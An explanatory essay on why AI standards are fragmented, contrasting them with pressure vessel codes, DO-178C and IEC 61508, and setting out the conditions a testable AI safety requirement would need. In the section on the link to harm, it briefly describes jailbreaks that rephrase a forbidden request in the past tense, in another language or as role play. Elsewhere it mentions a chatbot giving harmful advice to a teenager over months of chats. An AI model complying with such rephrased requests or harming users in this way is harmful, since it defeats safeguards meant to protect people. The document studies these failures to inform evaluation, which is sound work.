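# Why AI standards are fragmented, and how they differ from engineering codes

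## What a standard does, and what AI has in place of one

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that set out how organisations should build, test or manage AI systems. International committees write some of them, but governments, companies and research groups write many more documents that serve a similar purpose, and no single body decides which ones count. In older branches of engineering, an inspector can use a published rule to accept or reject a product such as a new pressure vessel, a closed tank that holds gas or liquid under pressure. A company that releases a new AI model usually points to a risk framework, test reports and benchmark scores, but no generally accepted rule sets the result at which an outside inspector would have to reject the model.

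The United States rule for pressure vessels on ships gives an idea of how much a rule of this kind settles in advance. The text, in CustomsMobile's *Standard hydrostatic test (modifies UG-99)*, requires nearly every vessel to pass a test under liquid pressure, and it gives the pressure as a formula:

test pressure ≥ 1.30 × maximum working pressure × (S at test temperature ÷ S at design temperature)

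The maximum working pressure is the figure stamped on the vessel. S is a stress value for the material, which the tester looks up in a published table. Metal generally weakens as it heats, so a vessel that will run hot needs a higher test pressure if it is tested cold. Suppose a vessel is stamped for 100 pounds per square inch, and its steel has a stress value of 20,000 at the test temperature and 16,000 at the design temperature. The ratio of the two stress values is 1.25, so the test pressure must be at least 1.30 × 100 × 1.25 = 162.5 pounds per square inch.

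The remaining paragraphs of the rule, which FindLaw reprints, set the other conditions for the test. The combined stress during the test may not exceed 90 percent of the yield stress, the level at which metal starts to deform permanently. The vessel and the liquid must be at about the same temperature. The pressure must stay on long enough for a thorough examination of all joints and connections. Any defect must be removed completely, and the builder may repair it only if the marine inspector approves. Two inspectors could disagree about whether an examination was thorough, but they could hardly disagree about whether the gauge reached 162.5.

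### Standards, codes, and what they can require

The usual definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies, and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use, and aims to achieve the best possible order in a given context. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. The definition goes back to ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), which is still in force.

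Much of this definition concerns how the document came about. It doesn't require a number or a test, and "guidelines" are enough to qualify. A document can therefore meet the formal definition of a standard without setting any requirement that a product could fail.

Some scholars use the word "standard" more broadly. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi cite a definition that also includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities, but they set it aside because it covers too many kinds of document. The narrow sense is also useful where safety is at stake, because it separates documents that went through a set procedure, in which outsiders could object, from those that a company or research group simply published.

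An engineering code is the strictest kind of standard, with design rules, test methods and pass marks that inspectors can check and governments can adopt as law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler and pressure vessel code supplies the stress tables for the ship rule, acknowledges that people often use "code" and "standard" interchangeably. The difference matters for AI because a field can have many standards but no code. Neither is binding by itself. ASME's *Standards & Certification FAQ* explains that the society cannot force any manufacturer, inspector or installer to follow its standards, which become mandatory only through a contract or a regulation.

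Standards also differ in what they regulate. A performance standard, as the White House's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (2017) defines it, states the required results and the criteria for verifying them, but leaves the method open. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a water pipe. A performance standard might set the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test to check that it does. Manufacturers can then use any material and shape that works. A design standard for the same pipe would prescribe copper of a given gauge and diameter, which would rule out stainless steel however well it performed. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible, to avoid impeding innovation.

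A process standard regulates the organisation instead of the product. ISO's management-system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, are of this type. They describe how a business should run its production and its efforts to improve, for instance to protect food safety or information security. A company can meet a process standard and still make a bad product, though the hope is that this happens less often.

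### From requirement to inspection

Conformity assessment is the work of finding out whether something meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". For the pressure vessel, the work runs through these steps:

1. Requirement: the vessel must hold its working pressure safely.
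2. Test method: bring the vessel and the liquid to about the same temperature, raise the pressure, hold it, and examine every joint.
3. Acceptance threshold: the vessel withstands at least 1.30 times its working pressure, corrected for temperature, and no defect remains.
4. Inspection: a qualified person examines the vessel, compares what he or she finds with the threshold, and accepts or rejects.

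Each step needs the one before it. An inspector without a threshold has nothing to compare a pressure reading with, and if there is no test method, two inspectors can apply the same threshold to readings that mean different things. Carnahan and Phelps describe testing as producing information about whether an object meets its requirements, so a laboratory can test an object correctly and report the results without passing or failing it. The formal statement that the object meets its requirements, which they call attestation, follows only after somebody has reviewed the evidence and reached a decision.

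The requirement also has to cover the right thing. Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot as an example. If the aim is electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not achieve it, even if every cord passes.

Who does the checking affects how much confidence the result deserves. ISO/IEC call a check first-party when the provider of what is being checked does it, second-party when a buyer or user does, and third-party when the checker is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A check by an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is still first-party. A manufacturer's own formal statement that its product conforms is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, and a statement by an independent organisation is called certification. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit cases where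 a failure would do little harm, where penalties for bad products are adequate, or where there is a way to remove such products from the market.

Accreditation is an independent attestation that the checkers themselves are competent. Under the boiler rules that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes, for example, an inspector must have passed a written examination and must work for an agency that ASME has accredited. That agency can be the inspection service of a state, a city or a Canadian province, or an insurer authorised to write boiler insurance. The stamp on the finished product is the manufacturer's own certification, but the manufacturer needs accreditation to use it.

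Checking may continue after a product goes on sale. In this stage, called surveillance, the checkers repeat some of the work at intervals, often on products from the open market. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples, test them again and report every year. Surveillance is important for AI because developers frequently update large language models (AI systems that process and produce text), so an old test report may describe a model that customers no longer use.

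### Risk frameworks, benchmarks and evaluation protocols

A risk framework sets out how an organisation identifies, judges and reduces the risks from its AI systems. The best-known public example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), this voluntary framework outlines internal processes and lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, but does not name specific evaluations, because those would depend on the technology and its use. NIST was encouraging more concrete "profiles" for that purpose. The institute contrasts this with the US federal standard for children's car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies even the water temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C).

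AI companies also write risk frameworks, mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each company has to follow the rules it wrote itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A simple, widely used example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that academic researchers released in 2020. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. Researchers can rank models by their scores, but MMLU has no passing score that would show a model is fit to give medical advice or do anything else.

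An evaluation protocol is the full set of instructions for a test, covering the tasks, tools, prompts, number of attempts and scoring. It includes the harness, which is the software that gives the model tasks and tools and manages its memory. The same benchmark can run under many protocols. In the original set-up for MMLU, the tester puts five solved questions from the same subject before each new one. Another tester might leave these out and let the model write down its reasoning before it answers, but would also report the result as an MMLU score.

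The choice of protocol can greatly change a model's measured success rate. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of five, its expected success rate is 20 percent under a protocol that allows a single attempt. If the protocol allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Real attempts are rarely fully independent, so the gain would usually be smaller. Both figures are correct, so a threshold of, say, 50 percent would be meaningless without a fixed number of attempts.

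| Document | Example | Who issues it | What it asks for | Pass mark | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Government agencies; companies, for their own models | Internal processes to find, judge and reduce risks | None in NIST's framework; a company may set its own | By default, the organisation itself |
| Evaluation protocol | MMLU with five solved questions in the prompt | Research groups, companies, government AI institutes | A test run under stated conditions | None, unless another document adds one | Whoever runs the test; others can repeat it if they have the instructions and access to the model |
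| Benchmark | The MMLU question set | Research groups and consortia | Answers to fixed tasks, under a fixed scoring rule | None; the score serves for comparison | The developer or an outside tester |

Some AI documents do allow for outside checking. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) notes that independent auditors can verify compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. These auditors mainly check how an organisation manages its systems. A company can also write thresholds into its own risk framework, which brings the framework closer to the pressure vessel rule. But if the same company also chooses the tests, runs them and can revise the threshold, every step remains first-party in ISO/IEC's sense.

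The line between standards and other documents is also less firm in practice than in formal definitions. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, report that guidance, benchmarks and technical reports from industry consortia and government AI institutes often function much as formal standards do. They also argue that a standard for advanced AI needs more detailed technical specifications beneath it, whereas for many mature products the standard is the lowest layer of the rules. Their case study concerned fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it represents every area. But their argument fits the steps above, because someone else must supply the test method and the threshold when a standard only says to evaluate a risk.

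### Three questions and the evidence on them

Several kinds of evidence help explain why no single body sets the standards for AI. The history of boilers and aircraft can show what came before a common code in those fields, although a few cases cannot prove that AI must take the same route. Theoretical work addresses the more basic question of whether anyone could write a testable safety requirement for a general-purpose model. The record of the standards bodies, and the European Union's attempt to commission standards to fit a law, show what happens when people try to write one.

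Comparing documents can partly show how the resulting mix differs from mature engineering. The useful comparisons are with the older engineering codes, the areas of machine learning that already have engineering standards, and the risk frameworks themselves. A close reading of a framework can establish what an organisation has committed to do, but not whether it does it.

Safety assurance means justified confidence, open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for its use. The evidence on how much assurance the mix provides comes from audits of benchmarks, repeated tests of the same model, and the incidents and audits of 2026. An audit can find faulty questions or wrong answer keys in a benchmark, and repeated tests can show how far a score depends on the protocol. An incident proves that a safeguard failed at least once, but measuring how often it holds requires other data.

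## How engineering codes came about in other fields

The American boiler code began in conditions a little like those of AI today. Steam boilers were in wide use, several organisations were writing rules for them, and nobody could fully explain why they failed. According to ASME, thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the 19th century, and most of the explosions drew only local attention. Engineers quickly learned how steam acts in a cylinder and how strong their materials were, but they knew much less about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion affects it, and what makes it burst.

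An insurer wrote some of the earliest common rules for boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, wrote its own standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, a history of the American boiler inspectors' organisation. ASME had already issued a code for conducting boiler trials in 1884. By 1890 the industry had agreed on a trial method and a specification, but both were voluntary and boilers continued to explode.

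On 10 March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. C. E. Roberts, a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, said he had found no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". The quotation is second-hand, from J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015), a contractor's account. If Roberts was right, closer inspection of the finished boiler would not have found the defect, and a rule on how to build boilers was the better remedy. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference". ASME's *140 Years and Counting* records that a five-man Board of Boiler Rules published the detailed requirements in 1908.

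Other states also wrote rules. Wisconsin adopted a code on 14 December 1914. The Industrial Commission of Wisconsin's *Boiler and Unfired Pressure Vessel Code* (1957) says the frequency of explosions had "compelled" the commission to attempt one. In 1911, ASME had appointed a committee to write a specification that every state could use. Brennan lists an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and a mechanical engineer under its chairman, John A. Stevens. The code appeared in 1915 as the 1914 edition, a book of 114 small pages.

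Rules still varied between states after a common code was published. C. E. Gorton, chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, described a boiler that carried 22 stamps, one for each state standard it had to meet. In June 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, called for an organisation that would hold inspectors everywhere to the same qualification. He and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors that December. Myers summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924, Brennan reports, 20,000 boilers bore the Board's stamp, 75 manufacturers could register boilers with it, and 338 inspectors held its commission.

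Adoption into law took much longer. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), the 1943 edition of the code's section on pressure vessels, lists a committee of adopting jurisdictions with representatives from 24 states, the District of Columbia, Hawaii and 17 cities, almost thirty years after the code's first edition. ASME now counts 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province as adopters, though each has adopted only "various Sections". States also amend what they adopt. A report to the Wisconsin Legislature found that all four neighbouring states had adopted the ASME code by reference and added their own changes.

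Even for boilers, no single body was in charge. ASME wrote and interpreted the code, the National Board qualified the inspectors, and each state or city kept legal authority over the boilers in its territory. But they all worked from the same code, which set definite requirements.

### The wall of a pressure vessel, worked through

One of those answers is the thickness of a vessel's wall. For a cylinder under internal pressure, CheCalc's *Pressure Vessel Design*, an engineering guide updated in May 2026, gives the current ASME formula as

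t = PR ÷ (SE − 0.6P)

- t is the minimum wall thickness in inches.
- P is the design pressure, here 150 pounds per square inch (psi).
- R is the inside radius, here 24 inches.
- S is the allowable stress, the most that the code lets the metal carry at the design temperature, here 20,000 psi.
- E is the joint efficiency, a discount for the welds, here 0.85.

With these values, t = (150 × 24) ÷ (20,000 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 150) = 3,600 ÷ 16,910, or about 0.21 inches. Higher pressure or a larger radius requires a thicker wall, and stronger steel allows a thinner one. The term 0.6P corrects for uneven stress through the wall and adds about half a percent to the thickness in this example. The formula applies only when the wall is no thicker than half the radius.

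None of the symbols looks like a safety factor, because most of the margin sits inside S. Lower, Oland and Rose (2022), in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*, a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, set out how the code arrives at the figure. Below the temperatures at which metal slowly stretches under load, S is the lowest of several values, chiefly the tensile strength (the stress at which the steel breaks) divided by 3.5 and two-thirds of the yield strength. Take a steel with a tensile strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength of 38,000. The two results are 20,000 and about 25,300, so S is 20,000. An older formula, which the Wisconsin Legislature still has on file from 1957, kept the margin in plain view:

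P = (tensile strength × t × E) ÷ (R × factor of safety)

With a factor of safety of 3.5, this formula gives an allowable pressure of about 151 psi for the same 0.213-inch wall, close to the 150 psi in the example.

Another part of the margin comes from E, the weld efficiency, and the code allows a thinner wall when the welds are inspected more thoroughly. CheCalc gives an efficiency of 0.70 with no X-rays, 0.85 when an inspector X-rays spots along the welds, and 1.00 when the X-rays cover them fully. The example vessel would need a wall 0.26 inches thick without X-rays and 0.18 inches thick with full X-rays.

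The builder then adds metal for corrosion. An eighth of an inch is a common starting point for carbon steel, although Lower and colleagues point out that the code does not mandate any corrosion allowance. That brings the wall to 0.338 inches, and the next standard plate is probably three-eighths of an inch, or 0.375. Once the eighth of an inch has corroded away, a quarter of an inch remains. If the radius is 24 inches after corrosion, the formula solved for P gives a maximum working pressure of 176 psi, somewhat above the design pressure.

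The pressure test comes next. CheCalc's factor of 1.3 matches the rule for pressure vessels on ships. If the steel has the same stress value at the test and design temperatures, a vessel stamped for 150 psi must be tested at 195 psi or more, and one stamped for 176 psi at about 229 psi or more. A rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature requires boilers to be tested at 1.5 times their working pressure. Tests that use gas instead of water have a factor of only 1.1, because compressed gas stores far more energy and would make a rupture much more dangerous.

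Passing the test shows that a vessel has no gross defect or leak, but not how far it is from bursting. At 195 psi the stress in a wall of the minimum thickness rises from 17,000 to about 22,100 psi, still far below the yield strength of 38,000 psi. Lower and colleagues add that the code contains no method for calculating burst pressure, so an engineer cannot work out a design's exact margin from the code alone. When researchers at the University of Kansas burst real vessels in the 1970s that followed the code's alternative rules, known as Division 2, the theoretical margins for those without sharp notches ran from about 2.8 to 3.2, depending on the steel. The assurance therefore comes from the calculation, the certified steel, the qualified welders and the test together.

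### Software, where no formula gives the answer

Software has no equivalent of the tables of material strengths that engineers use to predict when a part will fail. A program fails when some input or internal state triggers a mistake in its design, and it will normally fail again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call such failures systematic, to distinguish them from the random breakdown of parts. Standards for safety-critical software therefore regulate how people develop and check the program, and require more of this work where a failure would do more harm.

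DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, is the best-known example. RTCA, an American organisation that writes aviation standards, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way to satisfy its regulations, but an applicant may propose another. Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if the program failed, and the worst credible outcome determines the program's level.

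| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the code |
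| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and record-keeping. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Some objectives require someone other than the author to do the checking, and level A has the most of these.

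An example helps explain the last column. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is on. One test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B needs a second test in which the valve stays shut. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the pressure high, and one with only the pump on. Together they show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. An inspector can check this as objectively as a gauge reading, so software standards do have pass marks. But these pass marks measure how thoroughly people tested the program. DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any level, and a program can meet all 71 objectives while correctly implementing a requirement that was wrong from the start.

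IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates. For example, if a vessel would overheat dangerously once in ten years without intervention, and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years, its automatic shutdown may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. That falls in level 3, which covers failure rates from one in 10,000 demands to one in 1,000. The plant's operator or a regulator has to set the tolerable rate, because IEC 61508 does not.

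For the electronic parts, engineers can estimate the failure rate from records of how often similar parts break. They generally can't do this for software, so IEC 61508 provides tables of techniques, such as structured design, code review and various kinds of testing, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the choice. The target is a numerical failure rate, but the evidence that the software meets it is mostly about how the software was developed. Testing can't show that software meets the strictest targets, because a rate of one failure in a billion hours is too low to measure in any feasible number of trials.

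Neither standard links a measured property directly to a failure, as the vessel formula does, but both still specify what an assessor should look for. They require the developer to state in advance what the system should do and to point to the code that does it. This is hard to do for a trained neural network, which is one reason car and aircraft engineers have been writing separate standards for machine learning.

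### Did settled science and a single authority come first?

A common explanation for the state of AI standards is that the science is too young. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this explanation, arguing that AI standards have been slow to emerge because AI has no agreed definition, changes quickly and carries different risks in each use. The paper's workshops compared AI with banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, sustainable building and medical devices.

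The boiler code is a fair objection to the strong form of this view, that standards must wait for a complete theory. The 1914 edition came before fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks spread through metal, which engineers developed from the 1920s onwards. Lower and colleagues list brittle fracture among eight failure modes, which also include buckling, ductile rupture, creep, fatigue and stress corrosion. Even the current rules for ordinary vessels, in the code's Division 1, do not require a detailed stress analysis or account for fatigue. They require only that high local stresses around details of the vessel be kept to a level "consistent with experience".

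The 1943 edition acknowledged that it had gaps. Where it gave no complete details, the manufacturer had to propose a construction as safe as the rules provided elsewhere, and the inspector had to approve it. The committee also printed proposed changes in ASME's magazine for comment and revised the pressure vessel section nine times between 1927 and 1943. Technology was changing in those years too. According to Brennan, the first welded drum for a power boiler, the first X-ray examination of such welds and the first welded drum certified under the code all date from the 1930s. The code had grown from 114 pages to more than 16,000 by 2001.

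The objection has a limit, though, because the 1911 committee lacked a full theory of failure but had a gauge that measured pressure, a machine that pulled steel until it broke, and a rough formula that connected the two. When builders moved from rivets to welds, pressure and stress were still the right things to measure, so the committee could keep the framework and change the details. Standards can precede much of the science, but it is harder to find one that set a useful pass mark before anyone could measure something connected to the harm. Rapid change therefore seems the weaker of Narayanan and colleagues' two reasons by itself. The variety of uses seems more serious, since a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, unlike a boiler, which has one job.

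Most mature fields also have more than one rule-maker. For much of the 20th century, the United States had three main organisations of building officials, each with its own model building code. One code was used mainly in the Northeast and Midwest, one in the West and one in the South. A city could adopt any of the three and have a complete set of rules, but architects and manufacturers who worked across regions bore the extra cost of dealing with different codes. The three organisations set up the International Code Council in 1994 and published a joint code in 2000.

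Pressure vessels still have rival codes. ASME says its code has been a de facto international standard since 1972, yet Europe has EN 13445 and Britain has PD 5500. According to CheCalc, EN 13445 divides the tensile strength by 2.4 and PD 5500 by 2.35, while ASME's basic rules divide it by 3.5. All three also limit stress to two-thirds of the yield strength. For the steel in the example, with a tensile strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength of 38,000 psi, EN 13445 and PD 5500 would each permit a stress of about 25,300 psi, roughly 27 percent more than ASME's 20,000. The stress limit is only one part of each code, so the higher figure doesn't make the European vessel less safe. ASME's own Division 2 also allows higher stresses in return for more rigorous analysis.

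Fragmentation in boiler codes was different from fragmentation in AI standards. Getting 22 stamps on one boiler was needlessly expensive, but an inspector in any of those states could have rejected the boiler. A merger or mutual recognition can fix that problem. Merging several AI risk frameworks that contain no common test would produce a longer framework that still lacks one.

### What the mature fields share

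Common test methods explain a good part of the difference between these fields and AI, if neither complete science nor a single authority does. Two laboratories that pull apart the same grade of steel should get similar figures, and the ASME code includes specifications for the materials as well as the vessel. DO-178C similarly defines adequate coverage for software. AI benchmarks often have no such fixed protocol.

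Knowing how things fail matters as much. Lower and colleagues sort the eight failure modes by whether they arise in the material, design, fabrication or service, which makes it clear who is responsible for each. The designer must keep stress within the limits, the fabricator must weld properly, and the user must specify the loads and conditions the vessel will face. The list comes from a long record of accidents and is probably incomplete, but a committee can write a rule against each item on it. The code protects a vessel only under the conditions the user specified, so it gives no guarantee under heavier loads than the design allowed for.

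Inspectors apply the rules. The National Board qualifies them, but insurers, states and independent firms carry out the inspections, according to Boiler Connection's trade guide *What the National Board Is*. Manufacturers now register about 1.8 million items with the Board each year, by Brennan's figures, and the Board has 59 million data reports on file. AI has capable outside testers, but no common qualification for them and no comparable register of what they tested.

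Insurers also helped develop boiler codes. Hartford Steam Boiler had a financial reason to find bad boilers before they exploded, employed people to do it, and wrote a standard almost twenty years before Massachusetts passed its law. An insurance engineer then sat on the ASME committee. Boilers were well suited to insurance because there were many of them, they failed often enough for a company to learn from its losses, and one explosion rarely damaged another boiler elsewhere. A widely used AI model is harder to insure because the record of losses is short and a single flaw could cause claims from many customers at once.

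Finally, these codes have the backing of law. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *NB-132*, a set of model rules for states without boiler laws, says that guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law". The Board has an interest in such laws, but events from 1889 to 1905 give its claim some support. Legal adoption also depends on the other elements, because a legislature can't adopt a test that nobody has devised. Narayanan and colleagues report that a US workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years, and that regulators do not expect such rules to be novel because the rules draw on standards that consensus bodies have already written.

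### How much weight the comparison can bear

Historical evidence is strongest against sweeping claims, because one counterexample is enough to refute them. The boiler code shows that a standard can precede a full theory, and pressure vessels and buildings show that assurance doesn't require a single authority. DO-178C shows that engineers can agree on enforceable rules for a product with no strength formula.

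The evidence that codes made pressure vessels safer is much weaker. ASME, which is not a neutral judge of its own code, calls the safety record of vessels built to it outstanding. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, also credits codes and standards for the vessels' reliable service. More importantly, steel, welding and control equipment all improved over the same decades, and we can't observe how safe vessels in the United States would have been without a code. Software standards raise a similar problem. *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (Leveson, 1994) compares the two technologies and attributes the small number of computer-related accidents up to then to restraint in letting computers control dangerous equipment. Some of the credit that people give to software standards may belong to that restraint.

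The choice of cases also biases the evidence in favor of standards. Narayanan and colleagues deliberately studied fields where standards were already well established, and the boiler code is famous because it succeeded. A proper test would include technologies for which people tried and failed to write a code, or that disappeared before anyone finished one, but fewer histories of these have been written.

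The same weakness affects the popular view that AI will get its code after a disaster like the Brockton boiler explosion. Thousands of earlier explosions had not produced a common code. Brockton mattered, but it happened in a state that could legislate and in an industry that already had an insurer's standard, a trial method and an engineering society willing to write the text. Three or four cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions contributed. They also cannot show whether AI has, or could have, a measurement that relates to harm as pressure relates to a burst boiler wall, because that depends on the properties of the models.

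## Why AI models resist a testable safety requirement

An inspector can reject a pressure vessel because of a gauge reading, but only because engineers have already agreed what the reading means. To reject an AI model on safety grounds in the same way, an inspector would need five conditions to hold:

1. Defined property: there is an exact description of what the model must or must not do.
2. Repeatable method: independent laboratories that test the same model get about the same result.
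3. Known link to harm: someone has shown how the test result relates to harm in use.
4. Acceptance threshold: there is agreement on how good the result has to be.
5. Stable product: the model that people use is still the one that the laboratory tested.

Pressure vessels meet these conditions well enough in practice. For general-purpose models, which do many kinds of tasks for many kinds of users, all five are hard to meet, though some are much harder than others.

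### The five conditions, applied to a general-purpose model

Safety is harder to define for a model than for a vessel, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. The same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a nurse or someone who wants to start an outbreak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management for the most capable models. Established standards start from a product's intended use, but developers of these models also have to consider foreseeable misuse, and the methods for doing so are immature. Some harms also result from many answers together. The review cites the suicide of a 16-year-old in April 2025, after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice. A test that scores one answer at a time could miss much of this harm.

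Tests are hard to repeat because many AI systems involve chance. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same question can produce a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that a laboratory can remove this variation by fixing the hardware, the software versions and the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. But the model that customers use runs on many machines under changing loads, so the laboratory result may not match what they get. A single run can also mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, one run per prompt agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5 percent of the time.

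Results also depend on data. Developers often train and test their models on data that other people collected and only partly documented. According to Bisconti and Galisai, a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Two laboratories that write their own test questions on the same subject may therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, even if neither makes a mistake.

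The link to harm is probably the weakest of the five. Pressure causes the stress that bursts a vessel, and a formula connects the two. Bisconti and Galisai point out that for many AI systems nobody can offer a mechanistic explanation that engineers accept as proof of safety, so the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured arguments. A vessel wall that holds at 195 pounds per square inch will also hold at 150, but prompts have no such order. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from APIsec Research Labs on tests in which people play the part of attackers, cites published attacks that rewrite a forbidden request in the past tense, in another language or as a role play. A model that refuses the blunt version may still comply with one of these. Even a sound measurement of what a model can do does not measure risk, because risk also depends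 on who uses the model and what defences exist around it.

Setting an acceptance threshold means deciding how much harm is tolerable. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues contrast these figures with the thresholds that AI developers use, which are mostly levels of capability at which the developer has to add safeguards. Capability thresholds can be useful, but they do not specify the probability of harm, so it is hard to work out how strong the safeguards need to be.

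The tolerable miss rate also varies with the use. Bisconti and Galisai note that a rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, and customers may use the same general-purpose model for both. They propose general standards that would describe the families of tests and the documents developers must produce, with separate profiles that would set the thresholds for medicine, transport or banking.

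Finally, models change after testing. Developers update them and connect them to new tools, and the people and data around them change too. A full evaluation after every update would often cost too much, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to separate what developers can monitor continuously from what needs periodic testing, and to specify which changes require a new assessment. Boilers rarely gain new functions suddenly, but they do corrode and need repeat inspections, so this condition looks more manageable than the link to harm.

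### Three kinds of open problem

These difficulties need different remedies. Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems and sort them by type.

Some obstacles to a testable safety requirement reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. One example is machine unlearning, a group of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Existing methods suppress the knowledge in most situations, but users can often bring it back with clever prompts or a little extra training. Researchers have not agreed on how to make the removal last.

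Established risk management combines individual risks into a judgement about the whole product, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. Such a model may contribute to financial losses from cyberattacks, physical injury from weapons, discrimination and a gradual loss of trust, and these harms have no obvious common scale. It's also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

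The remaining type is poor implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it, or do it inconsistently. Some developers stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others apply stricter safeguards. Developers also often leave out the safety margin that regulatory documents call for.

Ziosi and colleagues label 18 of the problems as conflicts with established risk management, 12 as poor implementation and 8 as missing consensus, and leave one unlabelled. These counts are a rough guide because they depend on the reviewers' judgement, and the paper warns that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it poorly. Still, the counts give some reason to doubt that immature science fully explains the state of AI standards. A committee could write a rule on safety margins now, but it would have to wait for research before writing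 one that relies on durable unlearning.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose that a laboratory had solved the problems of definition and scoring, so that each test of a model gives a clear pass or fail. It could then try to show statistically that failures are rare. Let p be the unknown probability that the model fails any one test. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

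(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

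After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 percent, though the true rate could be far lower. A target of one failure in a million requires about 3 million tests with no failures. If one test fails, the number rises to about 4.7 million, provided the developer doesn't change the model. Repairing the fault produces a new model, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

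A bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate still allows many failures when a model is heavily used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of queries. A model that answers a million queries a day could therefore pass all 1,000 tests and still fail about 3,000 times a day.

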